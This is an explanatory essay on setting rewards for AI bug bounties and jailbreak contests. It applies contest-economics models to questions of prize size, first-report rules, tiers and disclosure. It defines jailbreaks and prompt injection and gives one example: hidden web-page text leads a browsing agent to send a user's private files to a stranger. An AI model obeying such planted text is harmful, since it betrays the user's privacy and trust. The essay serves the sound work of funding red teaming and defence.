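# Reward design for AI bug bounties and red teaming when contributor skill is unknown

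## How AI bug bounties work and what makes their rewards hard to set

An AI bug bounty is an AI company's standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid report of a flaw in its systems. Software companies adopted the practice first. It gives people who find flaws a lawful, paid way to report them, when they might otherwise publish or sell what they found. The people who look for flaws, called contributors here, may be security professionals, amateurs, or users of automated tools who understand little of what the tools find. The company has to set its rewards even though it often cannot tell which kind of contributor sent a report.

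Some of the flaws are ordinary software bugs, such as one that lets a customer read another customer's chats. Others arise only because the product contains an AI model. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards should block, such as instructions for making a weapon. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from its user's task.

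In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (April 2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues made an early proposal to extend bounties to AI, recommending that developers pilot "bias and safety bounties". One co-author, JB Rubinovitz, had already explored bounties for bias. The group argued that outsiders had too little incentive to report bias and safety problems, and no formal process for doing so. They also warned that the analogy with software bugs was imperfect, and listed how to set pay rates as an unsolved issue. Twitter ran an early bias bounty on its image-cropping algorithm in 2021, and according to *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on flaw reporting, programmes at Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic followed.

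A bounty is one of several ways to buy red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. In a red-teaming contest, the organiser sets a target, a period and a prize fund. Anthropic and HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for others, opened one in February 2025. Researchers tried to get past the filters on a demonstration version of the Claude model (HackerOne, *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*). The security company Gray Swan relaunched its contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

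In a paid expert engagement, by contrast, the developer chooses specialists beforehand and typically pays for their time. OpenAI's partnership with the firm Cathedral Systems, which TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* covers, fits this model in that OpenAI picked its testers rather than letting anyone take part. This works only if the developer can recognise a good tester in advance. A bounty avoids that problem by paying for results, but creates others.

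### From report to payment

Suppose a contributor discovers that hidden text on a web page can make an AI browsing agent send its user's private files to a stranger. The contributor writes down the steps and submits them, usually through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. The report then goes through triage, in which reviewers check whether it is valid and decide how serious it is.

In Bugcrowd's *Engineered Triage Guide* (2023), staff first check that a report is within the programme's scope, then whether someone has already reported the same flaw. They then try to reproduce the failure by repeating the contributor's steps, and ask for more detail if they cannot. After reproducing it, they assign a severity category, look at the impact of similar past reports, and agree the outcome with the company that owns the programme. HackerOne's *Agentic Validation* describes an automated tool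 that now does part of this work by proposing likely duplicates and a severity level. A human reviewer makes the final severity decision.

A company may add its own tests. For the hijacked browsing agent, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires that the attack work at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's safety and security teams may also pass the report between their two programmes, depending on where it fits.

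If the report passes review, the company accepts it and pays. On Bugcrowd, the company does this once it has reproduced the flaw and marked it as needing a fix, so the contributor doesn't have to wait for the repair. Bugcrowd calculates a suggested market rate from the flaw's priority and the company's security maturity, and the company can adjust it. The contributor has to hand over everything of value before the company decides whether the report is valid, how severe the flaw is and how much to pay. A contributor who disagrees can appeal to the platform's support staff.

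The outcome also goes on the contributor's record. According to HackerOne's *Report States*, a resolved report adds 7 points to a contributor's reputation score, a report with no valid, reproducible issue subtracts 5, and spam subtracts 10.

### How a jailbreak differs from a software bug

A typical software bug recurs each time somebody repeats the steps. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a jailbreak may work on one attempt and fail on the next. The payer therefore has to decide how reliably a jailbreak must work to earn a reward. This decision matters most for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a whole set of prohibited questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a test in which the company invited outsiders to attack a prototype of its classifiers, which are filters that screen what goes into and comes out of a model. Anthropic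 gave them ten forbidden queries and counted a success only if the model answered all ten in detail. A technique that works nine times in ten on each question, independently, would succeed on all ten in a single pass only about 35% of the time.

Severity is also harder to assess. A security engineer can often say what a software bug exposes, and to whom. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* points out that a jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who used it, which makes its impact on users difficult to judge. Its severity depends on what the model's answer would let somebody do, and judging that may require knowledge of biology or fraud more than of code. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine.

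Rewards are also hard to set because some of the problems that contributors report have no simple fix. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security vulnerability, which requires a fix, from an abuse risk, which is often inherent to a product feature, so the company can only add protections around it. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that flaws in AI models are often difficult to fix, and that those in a general-purpose model tend to persist in the products that others build on it. A technique may also work on several developers' models, in which case one company pays for knowledge that its competitors need too. Brundage and colleagues accepted that a bounty might pay for information about a weakness that has no ready fix, because accurate documentation of it is useful to the people who rely on the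 system.

The lack of a clean fix also makes it harder to decide who should get credit for finding a flaw. For software, Intigriti, another bounty platform, suggests treating two reports as the same flaw if the fix for the first would have fixed the second. Two jailbreaks that use the same trick in different words may have no discrete fix to compare. Google cited this difficulty, along with the problem of judging impact, as a reason for leaving jailbreaks out of its programme.

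### Four things "tiered" can mean

The simplest scheme is a flat reward, which pays the same amount for every valid finding. Contributors know in advance how much a valid finding will earn them, and nobody argues about amounts. But a flat reward encourages contributors to look for easy findings. If a minor flaw takes two hours to find and a serious one takes forty, contributors earn twenty times as much per hour by looking for minor flaws. The usual alternative is "tiered" rewards, a term people use for at least four different schemes.

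Under **severity tiers**, programmes pay more for findings they judge more harmful or important. Bugcrowd's scale, for example, runs from P1 (critical) to P5 (weaknesses that nobody can exploit). The higher payments make long searches for serious flaws worthwhile, which a flat reward does not. But every payment then depends on a severity judgement, and those judgements are least reliable for jailbreaks. A flat reward suits a programme that seeks one well-defined thing. OpenAI's private programme for biological risks is close to this. In July 2026 it offered a single sum of $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, with smaller discretionary awards for partial success (OpenAI, 2026).

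**Loyalty tiers** are payments or bonuses that rise with a contributor's record. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that OpenAI added five tiers to its security bounty in November 2026. In an example from Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità*, a base award of $100,000 for an exceptional flaw is multiplied by 1.30 because the affected feature is new and by 1.15 because the report is of high quality. The top loyalty bonus raises the total to $171,925, which implies a further multiplier of 1.15. Without a loyalty bonus, the same report would earn $149,500. Loyalty tiers use past success as a rough sign of skill and give proven contributors a reason to stay, but an able newcomer earns less for identical work.

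**Prizes by rank.** With these prizes, a contributor's pay depends on how others do. In a winner-takes-all scheme, the whole prize goes to one successful contributor, usually the first. OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person with a universal jailbreak for ten questions, and a separate $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered using several prompts. Leaderboard prizes spread the money over more places. Equal sharing splits the prize among all who succeed before the deadline, regardless of rank. With a fixed prize fund, the organiser knows the maximum bill at the start, but contributors take on the risk of doing good work and coming second. A flat reward for each finding costs the organiser more as people find more.

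**Graded access** tiers determine who may take part and need not affect the reward amounts. GitHub, the code-hosting company, split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Bugcrowd gives contributors with a good record faster triage and access to invitation-only programmes. Anthropic restricted entry to a programme in 2025 so that it could answer submissions promptly, according to its post *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). OpenAI's programme for biological risks restricts access but keeps a flat reward, combining a single headline sum with an application form, a selection step and a non-disclosure agreement.

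### Skill and effort that the payer cannot see

Skill is private information, since contributors have some idea of how good they are but the payer sees only the reports they send in. Effort is almost as hard to observe. In Anthropic's test of its prototype filters, 183 active participants spent what the company estimated as more than 3,000 hours over two months. That averages about 16 hours each, but a handful of experts could have done nearly all the work.

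When a programme produces few findings, the system may be robust, or able people may have stayed away or signed up and barely tried. A reward scheme therefore has to attract people who can find difficult flaws and motivate them to work hard once they have joined. The same payment may do one well and the other badly. An hourly fee can bring in a skilled person but give them little reason to persist through the difficult final part of the search. A large prize for a rare success strongly encourages persistence, but it may put off skilled people who cannot afford weeks of unpaid searching.

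Contributors also have different kinds of skill, so the payer can't rank them on a single scale and pick the top few. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018) studied 35 public software bounties in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* and concluded that each contributor could expect to find only a limited number of bugs in any one programme. They read this as support for an older theory that each person has a particular mix of skills and mindset, and so finds flaws that others would miss. If that holds for AI models, a developer that admits only proven contributors will receive fewer poor reports but also miss some flaws.

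The effect of a higher reward is also unpredictable. Economists describe the response as an elasticity, the percentage change in findings divided by the percentage change in reward. With an elasticity of 0.5, raising the reward by 10% brings 5% more findings. The elasticity depends on who responds, since existing contributors may work longer or new ones of unknown ability may join.

### The first-report rule and duplicates

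Most bounties pay only the first person to report a given flaw. Bugcrowd's *Earning Cash Rewards* states this rule and also excludes from payment any flaw that the company already knew about and had entered in the system. A later valid report of the same flaw counts as a duplicate and earns no cash on Bugcrowd, although a duplicate of a critical flaw earns 10 reputation points, compared with 40 for the original.

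Companies pay only the first person to report a flaw because a duplicate report does not help them fix it. The rule also rewards speed. But contributors search separately and cannot see one another's submissions, and others can usually still find a reported flaw until the company repairs it. Several people therefore spend time on the same flaw, especially if it is easy to find. Suppose ten contributors each have an independent 30% chance of finding a particular flaw. On average three will find it, but the company pays only one. If every finder is equally likely to be first, each can expect about 32% of the advertised reward. With only one rival, the figure would be 85%. Contributors rarely know how many rivals they have, so they cannot tell what the offer is worth to them.

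Duplicate reports can still have some value to the company. Intigriti's *Preventing the growing costs of repeat and duplicate bug bounty submissions* notes that repeated reports can indicate that a flaw is easy to discover and deserves higher priority. Under the first-report rule, the company gets this information without paying the people who supply it.

Some programmes soften the rule. In an older version of GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, a later report that showed a more serious impact earned the difference between the rewards for the two severity levels. Under HackenProof's *Judging / Triaging*, people who find the same flaw in a code audit contest share the reward equally. If two people find the only high-severity flaw, each gets half of the budget for that level. Sharing invites a different abuse. If one of the two also filed the flaw under nine extra accounts, that person would hold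 ten of the eleven shares.

A more elaborate idea, which Maillart and colleagues credit to Ozment, is to raise the reward over time. It starts at R₀ and rises at a steady rate ε, so a finder who reports at time t receives R₀ + εt. The increase is meant to compensate for flaws becoming harder to find. A finder who waits could earn more, but risks getting nothing if someone else reports the flaw first. Choosing R₀ and ε well, however, requires facts the company lacks: how much work a flaw takes to find, how many people are looking, and how likely they are to find the same flaws.

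### Findings that help people who did not pay

The other difficulty is spillover, the benefit that one contributor's finding gives to other participants or other developers. A contributor who learns how a successful jailbreak worked can skip the dead ends and try variations, and another company can test its own model against the same technique. But the finder earns money only for the report. Under a first-report rule, a contributor who explains a half-finished idea to others earns nothing for it and may help one of them win the reward. OpenAI's multiplier for high-quality reports pays for some explanation, since a reliable proof of concept helps its engineers isolate and fix the bug, but that benefit goes to OpenAI.

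Publishing every finding would benefit more people, but it would also give working attacks to those who mean harm. That risk is an understandable reason for secrecy when the subject is biological weapons. The non-disclosure agreement for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covers all prompts, model outputs, findings and communications. With this secrecy, the next contributor can't build on earlier findings, and other developers may not learn that their models share the weakness.

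Brundage and colleagues saw the same problem in how companies handle AI incidents. Companies seldom publish their own failures because they bear the drawbacks alone while others learn from them. They suggested that red teamers from different organisations could work together and share the cost, which would also benefit smaller developers. They named proprietary information as a main obstacle. A more basic limit on an individual bounty is that the developer setting the reward has little reason to pay for what its competitors gain.

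## Models of prizes when ability is private

A company has to decide how large a prize to offer, how many people to invite and whether to split the money. Economists study these decisions with contest models. In most of them, each contributor knows their own ability but nobody else's, and takes part only if the expected reward is worth the effort. The best prize differs between models, mainly because their assumptions differ about what a contributor can choose and how ability affects the chance of winning.

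### How contributors decide whether to search

Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan (2023), in *Crowdsearch*, built a model that fits a bug bounty closely. A company invites n people to look for one flaw and offers a prize V. Each person has a private search cost c, mostly in time, which represents ability because a skilled person can do the same search at lower cost. Everybody knows F(c), the share of people whose cost is c or less, but not anyone else's individual cost. Each person decides whether to search, and everyone who searches has the same independent chance q of finding the flaw. If several people find it, the company gives the prize to one of them at random.

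In equilibrium, where nobody would gain by changing their own decision, people search if their cost is below a cut-off c* and stay out if it is above.

The cut-off follows from a few steps. Each invited person searches with probability F(c*), and so finds the flaw with probability qF(c*). The chance that at least one of the n people finds it is therefore 1 − (1 − qF(c*))ⁿ. If that happens, the company pays V. On average, nF(c*) people are searching, and all of them have equal chances, so dividing the expected payment by the expected number of searchers gives what each one can expect to earn. Somebody whose cost is exactly c* must break even:

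c* = V(1 − (1 − qF(c*))ⁿ) / (nF(c*))

A larger prize or a flaw that is easier to find raises the cut-off and brings in people with higher costs. Inviting more people lowers the cut-off because each person faces more competition.

Although the model chooses a winner at random, it also covers equal sharing, because a contributor who cares only about average earnings values a one-in-three chance of $9,000 the same as a certain $3,000. It fits the first-report rule less well, because it gives faster people no advantage.

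### A worked example

Suppose the prize is $10,000, a searcher finds the flaw half the time, and search costs are uniformly distributed between $2,000 and $10,000. Then the probability that a searcher's cost is at most c is F(c) = (c − 2,000)/8,000.

With two people invited, the right-hand side of the equation simplifies to 5,000 − 1,250F. The left-hand side, c*, equals 2,000 + 8,000F. Setting them equal gives 9,250F = 3,000, so F is about 0.324 and c* is about $4,595. Each person has a 0.5 × 0.324 = 16.2% chance of both searching and succeeding. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.838², or 29.8%.

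As the company invites more people, the cut-off falls towards $2,000, the lowest cost that anybody has. The share of people who search shrinks towards zero, but the expected number of searchers settles at a fixed value, κ. It satisfies

2,000 = 10,000(1 − e^(−0.5κ))/κ

which gives κ ≈ 4.46. The chance of finding the flaw is 1 − e^(−0.5κ), or 89.3%. If the prize is $20,000, κ rises to about 9.93 and the chance to 99.3%.

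| People invited | Prize | Cut-off cost | Expected number searching | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $5,000 | 0.4 | 19% |
| 2 | $10,000 | $4,595 | 0.6 | 30% |
| 10 | $10,000 | $3,414 | 1.8 | 60% |
| Unlimited | $10,000 | $2,000 | 4.5 | 89% |
| Unlimited | $20,000 | $2,000 | 9.9 | 99% |

Even an unlimited crowd can miss the flaw, because on average only four or five people find it worthwhile to search, and each has a 50% chance of missing it. If more people searched, each would expect to earn less than $2,000. As the crowd grows, the chance of finding the flaw approaches 100% only if some people have no net cost of searching, perhaps because they enjoy it or want the reputation.

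For an unlimited crowd, the result depends only on r = qV/c_min, which is a lone searcher's expected winnings divided by the lowest search cost in the crowd. The chance of success P satisfies P = 1 − e^(−rP). If r is 1 or less, nobody searches. The chance is 37% at r = 1.25, 89% at r = 2.5 (as in the example), and 99% at r = 5. Doubling the prize therefore raises the chance of success far more when the prize is barely large enough to attract searchers than when success is already likely.

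Gersbach and colleagues also derived the best prize for a company that values the flaw at W and can attract an unlimited crowd:

V* = W·c_min·(ln(Wq) − ln(c_min)) / (Wq − c_min)

With the costs and success rate above, a flaw worth $100,000 to the company justifies a prize of about $13,400, which gives a 96% chance of finding it. A flaw worth $1 million justifies only about $22,200. The company needs q and c_min to calculate these prizes, but it usually knows neither.

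### When a bigger crowd finds less

Gersbach and colleagues proved that an extra invitation can lower the chance of success, although each one helps in the worked example. In one of their cases, nearly everyone has a high cost, only a few people are very able, and anyone who searches is certain to find the flaw. When two people are invited, each has a 17% chance of a cost below the cut-off. With four, the extra competition lowers the cut-off only slightly, but so many people have costs near it that each person's chance falls to 8%. The chance of finding the flaw therefore drops from 31.1% to 29.2%. That chance starts rising again when a fifth person is invited.

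The effect is small in both of their examples, and they showed that it disappears when the flaw is hard enough to find. If each searcher will probably fail, one more rival barely lowers the others' chances of winning. Inviting many people is therefore least risky for the company when the flaw is hard to find.

Adding an expert can lower the overall chance of success for the same reason. Suppose the company pays an expert to search whatever the cost, and the expert can win the prize on the same terms as everyone else. In the two-person case above, adding an expert with an 11% chance of success would reduce the overall chance from 31.1% to 29.2%, because the other two become less willing to search. A good enough expert would raise the overall chance despite this effect. So a company that runs its own search alongside a bounty has to consider whether its team is good enough to make up for discouraging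 outsiders.

### One prize or several

*The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2000) lets contributors choose how hard to work, which *Crowdsearch* does not. The person who makes the most effort wins the first prize, the next wins the second, and so on. Everybody bears the burden of their own effort, whether or not they win. The organiser has a fixed prize fund and wants as much total effort as possible.

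If each extra hour of work is as hard for contestants as the last, or easier, the organiser should put all the money into one prize. If each hour is harder than the last, several prizes may be better. A larger first prize makes everyone work harder, especially the ablest. A larger second prize encourages people of middling and low ability, who are more likely to come second than first, but it makes the ablest work less because they lose less money by missing first place. When each extra hour is harder than the last, the extra work from middling contestants can outweigh the work lost from the ablest. Moldovanu and Sela found that several prizes could remain best even when the organiser used entry fees to exclude the weakest contestants.

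In a bounty, whether extra effort gets harder or easier probably depends on how people work. Someone who tests models in the evenings after a full-time job gives up more with each additional hour, which leaves room for several prizes. A single prize is better suited to someone who has built an automated attack tool, because they do a lot of work at the start and little for each further attempt.

Baranski and Goel (2025), in *The effect of competition in contests*, studied the same kind of contest with a limited number of ability levels. They confirmed that a single prize produces the most effort when costs are proportional to effort or grow more slowly, provided that ability varies and is private. But with eleven contestants, each either able or weak, and costs proportional to effort, moving money from fifth prize to fourth increases expected effort only if each contestant has at most a 70%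 chance of being weak. Larger gaps between prizes encourage able people, who compete for the higher places, and discourage weak ones. The organiser of a leaderboard contest who doesn't know how common able people are therefore can't tell whether steeper lower prizes will increase effort, although moving money to first prize always does when costs are proportional to effort.

The best way to divide prizes depends on whether ability varies. Baranski and Goel also covered the case where everyone has the same, publicly known ability, which Fang, Noe and Strack had studied earlier. In that case, if each extra hour of work is harder than the last, making prizes more unequal always reduces effort. The best scheme gives an equal prize to everyone except the person who comes last.

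Models also disagree about which prizes attract the most participants. Ghosh and Kleinberg (2014), in *Behavioral Mechanism Design*, modelled people who choose whether to enter a contest but not how much effort to put in. In the later published version, which Gersbach and colleagues summarise, each person knows the quality of what they would submit, and entering costs everybody the same. A fixed number of equal prizes then attracts the most entrants and so produces the best submissions. In *Crowdsearch*, where people also choose only whether to enter, a single prize attracts the most searchers.

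The two models differ in what ability does. In Ghosh and Kleinberg's model, ability determines rank, so the least able entrant has little hope of winning a single top prize. Several equal prizes give that person a reason to enter. In *Crowdsearch*, searching takes less effort for abler people, but they are no more likely to win, so the least able entrant has the same chance as anyone else. Splitting the fund into a first and second prize discourages entry in this model because nobody collects the second prize unless two people find the flaw.

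However, the company can sometimes do better by attracting fewer searchers. In a two-person example from *Crowdsearch*, the flaw is worth 2, the prize fund is 1, and anyone who searches will find the flaw. A single prize gives an 88.9% chance that the flaw is found and leaves the company with 0.89 on average after paying the winner. Splitting the fund into prizes of 0.75 and 0.25 lowers the chance to 84% but leaves the company with 0.96 on average, because it often doesn't have to pay the second prize. The company could do equally well with one smaller prize, and it never needs more than one prize if it can choose the total as well as the split.

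*When Everyone Can Submit* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a contest that receives too many entries because AI tools make them easy to produce. It finds that, if costs are proportional to effort, the organiser gets the best top entry by admitting only the two ablest people and giving one of them the whole prize. This requires the organiser to rank everyone's ability before the contest starts. The paper's numerical tests allow for errors in this ranking, but the organiser of a bounty open to strangers may have no information to rank them by.

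### Letting contributors sort themselves

A company that can't rank contributors may be able to get them to reveal their ability by offering them choices. DiPalantino and Vojnovic (2009) modelled people whose skill is private choosing among several contests with different rewards. According to the review in *Crowdsearch*, they found that people separate by skill, with the most skilled competing for the highest rewards. Weaker people do better competing for smaller prizes against less able rivals.

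Severity tiers can separate people in a similar way. Suppose a week spent looking for minor flaws gives a novice a 40% chance of finding one and an expert a 60% chance. A week spent looking for serious flaws gives the novice a 1% chance and the expert a 30% chance. With a flat reward of $1,000, both look for minor flaws. The expert expects to earn $600 a week that way, compared with $300 from looking for serious ones.

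If the company instead pays $500 for a minor flaw and $10,000 for a serious one, the expert switches to serious flaws, which are now worth $3,000 a week to the expert, against $300 for minor ones. The novice still prefers minor flaws, which bring in $200 a week against $100 for serious ones. But if the company paid more than $20,000 for a serious flaw, the novice would switch too. The tiers separate the two people only if the gap between the rewards is neither too small nor too large, and choosing it well requires some idea of how likely each kind of person is to succeed.

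A real bounty probably sorts contributors by skill less than the contest model predicts, for two reasons. First, DiPalantino and Vojnovic's contestants choose between separate contests, while many bounty contributors just search, and the company assigns a tier to whatever they find. Second, severity measures harm, not difficulty, so a high reward for a very harmful but easily found flaw does little to attract skilled people in particular. Separate, clearly defined challenges would match the model better than a single programme with a severity scale.

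Another possibility is to let people choose between payment contracts. *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) models a worker whose project may be impossible, just as a bounty may have no flaw to find. The worker knows whether their ability is high or low, but the company can see neither ability nor effort. The worker becomes more doubtful after each unsuccessful week, and at some point it makes sense to stop.

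A more able person should sometimes give up sooner, because their failures are stronger evidence that there is nothing to find. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a flaw exists, a week's work costs 5% of what finding it is worth, and success ends the search. Someone with a 50% chance each week of finding an existing flaw should stop after four unsuccessful weeks, while someone with a 20% chance should stop after five.

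Halac and colleagues showed that the company does best by offering two contracts and letting the worker choose. The able worker's contract carries enough risk to put off the weaker one, for example by combining a payment at the start with a large penalty for failing by the deadline. The able worker then searches for the efficient length of time. The weaker one usually has to stop too early, because a longer search would make their contract more attractive to the able worker, whom the company would then have to pay more. The company could avoid stopping the weaker worker too early if it could observe either ability or effort.

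Suppose a bounty offers such a choice between two contracts. The first pays $2,000 at the start and a further $3,000 for success, while the second pays $10,000 for success only. Someone with a 20% chance of success expects $2,600 from the first contract and $2,000 from the second. Someone with a 60% chance expects $3,800 and $6,000. They pick different contracts, so the company learns something about each person's chance of success.

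Anyone can take the $2,000 and do no work. In the basic version of Halac and colleagues' model, the company can recover the money through penalties or charge a fee in advance. Penalties would be hard to collect from strangers, who may use pseudonyms and live in many countries. The company could ask for a deposit, but that would exclude able people who can't afford one. The model also has only one worker, so it leaves out competition and learning from other people's results. It is mainly useful here for showing why letting contributors choose their own terms could work, and what the company would have to enforce.

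### Planting a flaw to attract searchers

Contributors may stay away because they doubt there is anything to find. Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024), in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, proposed that a company deliberately insert a flaw and offer a reward for finding it too. The planted flaw has no value to the company, but it increases the chance that a searcher will earn something. People who come for both rewards may then find a real flaw.

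In this model, the company needs only one planted flaw. A planted flaw serves only to attract searchers, so the company gets the most from its money by putting the whole reward on the easiest one to find. Planting a flaw helps most when the company values real flaws highly, thinks they are likely to exist, or has too small a budget to attract enough searchers otherwise.

The worked example, with its unlimited crowd, $10,000 budget and $2,000 minimum cost, shows how large the effect could be when the real flaw has only a 50% chance of existing. If the company offers the whole budget for the real flaw, fewer than one person searches on average, and the crowd finds the flaw 37% of the time when it exists. If the company offers $5,000 for the real flaw and $5,000 for a planted one that every searcher will find, about 3.4 people search on average, and the chance of finding the real flaw when it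 exists rises to 82%. The company's expected bill also rises, from about $1,900 to $6,900, so the change pays off only if finding a real flaw is worth more than roughly $22,000 to it.

This calculation holds only if everyone who searches has a full chance of finding the real flaw. But someone might find the easy planted flaw, collect the reward and stop. A very easy one could also attract people who have no chance of finding anything else. A harder planted flaw would reduce these problems but attract fewer searchers.

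Contributors also have to believe that the planted flaw exists. Gersbach and colleagues suggested several ways to prove it. The company could publish a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the flaw's details in advance without revealing them, and open it when the programme ends. A zero-knowledge proof would let contributors verify at the start that the flaw exists without learning where it is, but this is harder to do for practical software.

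If nobody reports a planted flaw, the company has reason to suspect that few people searched seriously, rather than that its system is robust. It could also give priority to reports from people who found the planted flaw. For AI models, a known jailbreak in a demonstration version could serve the same purpose. Leaving one in a live product would be riskier, since a malicious user could find it too. Random variation in a model's answers would also make it harder to prove that the jailbreak worked.

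### From one flaw to many jailbreaks

The company in the basic *Crowdsearch* model wants to find one flaw and gains nothing from a second report. A developer testing its safeguards usually wants to know about many different jailbreaks. *Contest Design with Threshold Objectives* (Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg, 2021) comes closer to this aim, with an organiser whose benefit depends on how many contestants submit work that passes a set standard. This still doesn't fully describe the developer's interest, because ten reports of the same trick are worth less to the developer than reports of ten different tricks.

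Gersbach and colleagues extended their model to several flaws with a separate reward for each. Whether this works depends on how much the searches for different flaws overlap. Suppose there are four different jailbreaks and the company offers $2,500 for each. A searcher has a 50% chance of finding any given one, and the lowest cost of searching is again $2,000. If one search gives a searcher a chance at all four, the total expected reward is the same as with a single $10,000 prize. The same number of people search, and an unlimited crowd finds each jailbreak 89% of the time. But if every jailbreak needs its own $2,000 search, even a lone searcher can expect only $1,250 from each search, so nobody searches.

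The first case seems more realistic for simple jailbreaks, since a person who has learned how an AI model responds can try many variations with little effort. This case also weakens the argument for a single prize. When different people are likely to find different jailbreaks, paying for each distinct one rewards work that a single prize would leave unpaid. A universal jailbreak is closer to the original prize model, because the developer can define it in advance and one success is enough to show that the safeguards have failed.

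A universal jailbreak is also likely to be hard to find, so a larger crowd is less likely to backfire, but the prize may have to be very large. Suppose, for illustration, that each searcher has a 5% chance of success and the lowest cost of searching is $2,000. Nobody would then search for a prize below $40,000. A prize of $50,000, the amount OpenAI offered for a universal jailbreak in its private biological programme, may look generous, but even an unlimited crowd would succeed only 37% of the time. At $100,000, it would succeed 89% of the time.

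Disputes over severity have a similar effect. Suppose contributors expect half of all successful jailbreaks to earn nothing because the company rejects or downgrades them. A $10,000 prize is then worth only $5,000 to them. In the worked example, this would reduce an unlimited crowd's chance of success from 89% to 37%. The company would have to offer $20,000 to restore it, though clearer rules could do the same without a higher prize. Uncertain severity also makes sorting less reliable, since an expert can't choose the high tier without knowing which findings will qualify for it.

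In *Optimal Contest Design*, Letina, Liu and Netzer found that when an organiser can measure effort only imperfectly, prizes should be as equal as the contest allows. This is a reason not to make large payments depend on small differences in judged severity. But Baranski and Goel place the result among models in which everyone's ability is known, so it can't settle how to attract skilled people the organiser doesn't know. According to *Optimal contests* (2024), the same three economists used a contest in a separate 2020 paper to give a lenient reviewer a reason to punish people who shirk. Bounty contributors may worry more about a strict reviewer who saves the company money by marking their work down. If the company must pay out the whole prize fund, it no longer has that incentive, because a lower mark for one person only moves money to someone else.

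## Models of search when contributors learn from each other

One contributor's search can affect another's through news and through technique. If a company announces that somebody has found a universal jailbreak, everyone else learns that one exists, and if weeks pass with no announcement, they begin to doubt it. This news affects whether they think it worthwhile to keep searching. Contributors can also reuse each other's techniques, which changes how well they search. A reward scheme that works well for one of these effects may work badly for the other.

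### When news of failure stops the search

*Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) studies the effect of telling contributors about each other's results during a contest. In the model, a company wants a single success and offers a fixed prize, but nobody knows whether success is possible. The company decides how successful contributors divide the prize and what results to disclose during the contest. In a public contest, it announces every success immediately, so silence means nobody has succeeded. In a hidden contest, it announces nothing until the deadline.

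Halac and colleagues found that a company can sometimes do better by hiding a contest's results and sharing the prize equally than by running a public winner-takes-all contest. But they also proved that the public winner-takes-all contest does at least as well as any other public contest or any other winner-takes-all contest, so neither change helps on its own. Sharing the prize makes success less rewarding, and hiding results makes people worry that somebody has already won.

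Suppose two equally able contributors have two rounds to look for a jailbreak. There is a 50% chance that one exists. If it does, each attempt has an independent 50% chance of finding it. Each attempt takes time worth $1,020, and the prize is $10,000.

Start with the public winner-takes-all contest, where two people who succeed in the same round split the prize. In round one, a contributor who succeeds has a 50% chance of having to split, so success brings $7,500 on average. The attempt succeeds 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5), which makes it worth $1,875. Both people try. If both fail, they revise their belief that a jailbreak exists:

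(0.5 × 0.5²) / (0.5 × 0.5² + 0.5) = 0.125 / 0.625 = 0.2

A second attempt is now worth at most 0.2 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $1,000, and only $750 if the other person tries too. Neither amount covers the cost of an attempt, so both people stop. If a jailbreak exists, they find it 1 − 0.5² = 75% of the time.

Now suppose the company hides the results and splits the prize equally. A contributor who fails in round one knows only about their own failure, so their belief falls less:

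(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5) = 1/3

If a jailbreak exists and the other person uses both rounds, they have a 75% chance of finding it by the deadline. Success therefore pays $5,000 with 75% probability and $10,000 otherwise, or $6,250 on average. The second attempt is worth 1/3 × 0.5 × $6,250, about $1,042, which just covers the cost. Both people continue, and if a jailbreak exists, at least one of them finds it 1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94% of the time.

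The company gets this extra searching without raising the prize, but each contributor's expected profit falls from $855 in the public contest to about $559 in the hidden one, because contributors make more attempts and sometimes look for something the other has already found. People who can choose between programmes may therefore prefer the public contest. Halac and colleagues took the number of contestants as given and left free entry for later work.

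### Why hiding results works only with a shared prize

Neither change helps by itself in this example. If the company hides the results but keeps winner-takes-all, a second-round success pays only if the other person failed in round one. A contributor deciding whether to continue therefore has to assume that the other person failed, so hiding the failure doesn't make them more confident. There is also a one-in-six chance that the other person has already won the prize. The second attempt is worth $625 if both people make one, and about $833 if only one does.

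If the company announces results but shares the prize, two failures still reduce the belief to 20% and end the search. But if one person succeeds, the other knows that a jailbreak exists and can expect $2,500 from another attempt, so they spend a round looking for something the company already has. Sharing also encourages waiting. Someone who expects the other to search in round one makes about $728 by searching too, but $855 by waiting for the result before deciding whether to search.

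With both changes, a contributor who has failed doesn't know whether the other contributor succeeded. If the other also failed, continuing isn't worth the effort. If the other succeeded, continuing is worthwhile, because the jailbreak certainly exists and half the prize is still available. The chance that the other succeeded is enough to keep the contributor searching, and the company benefits from this extra search when neither has found a jailbreak yet.

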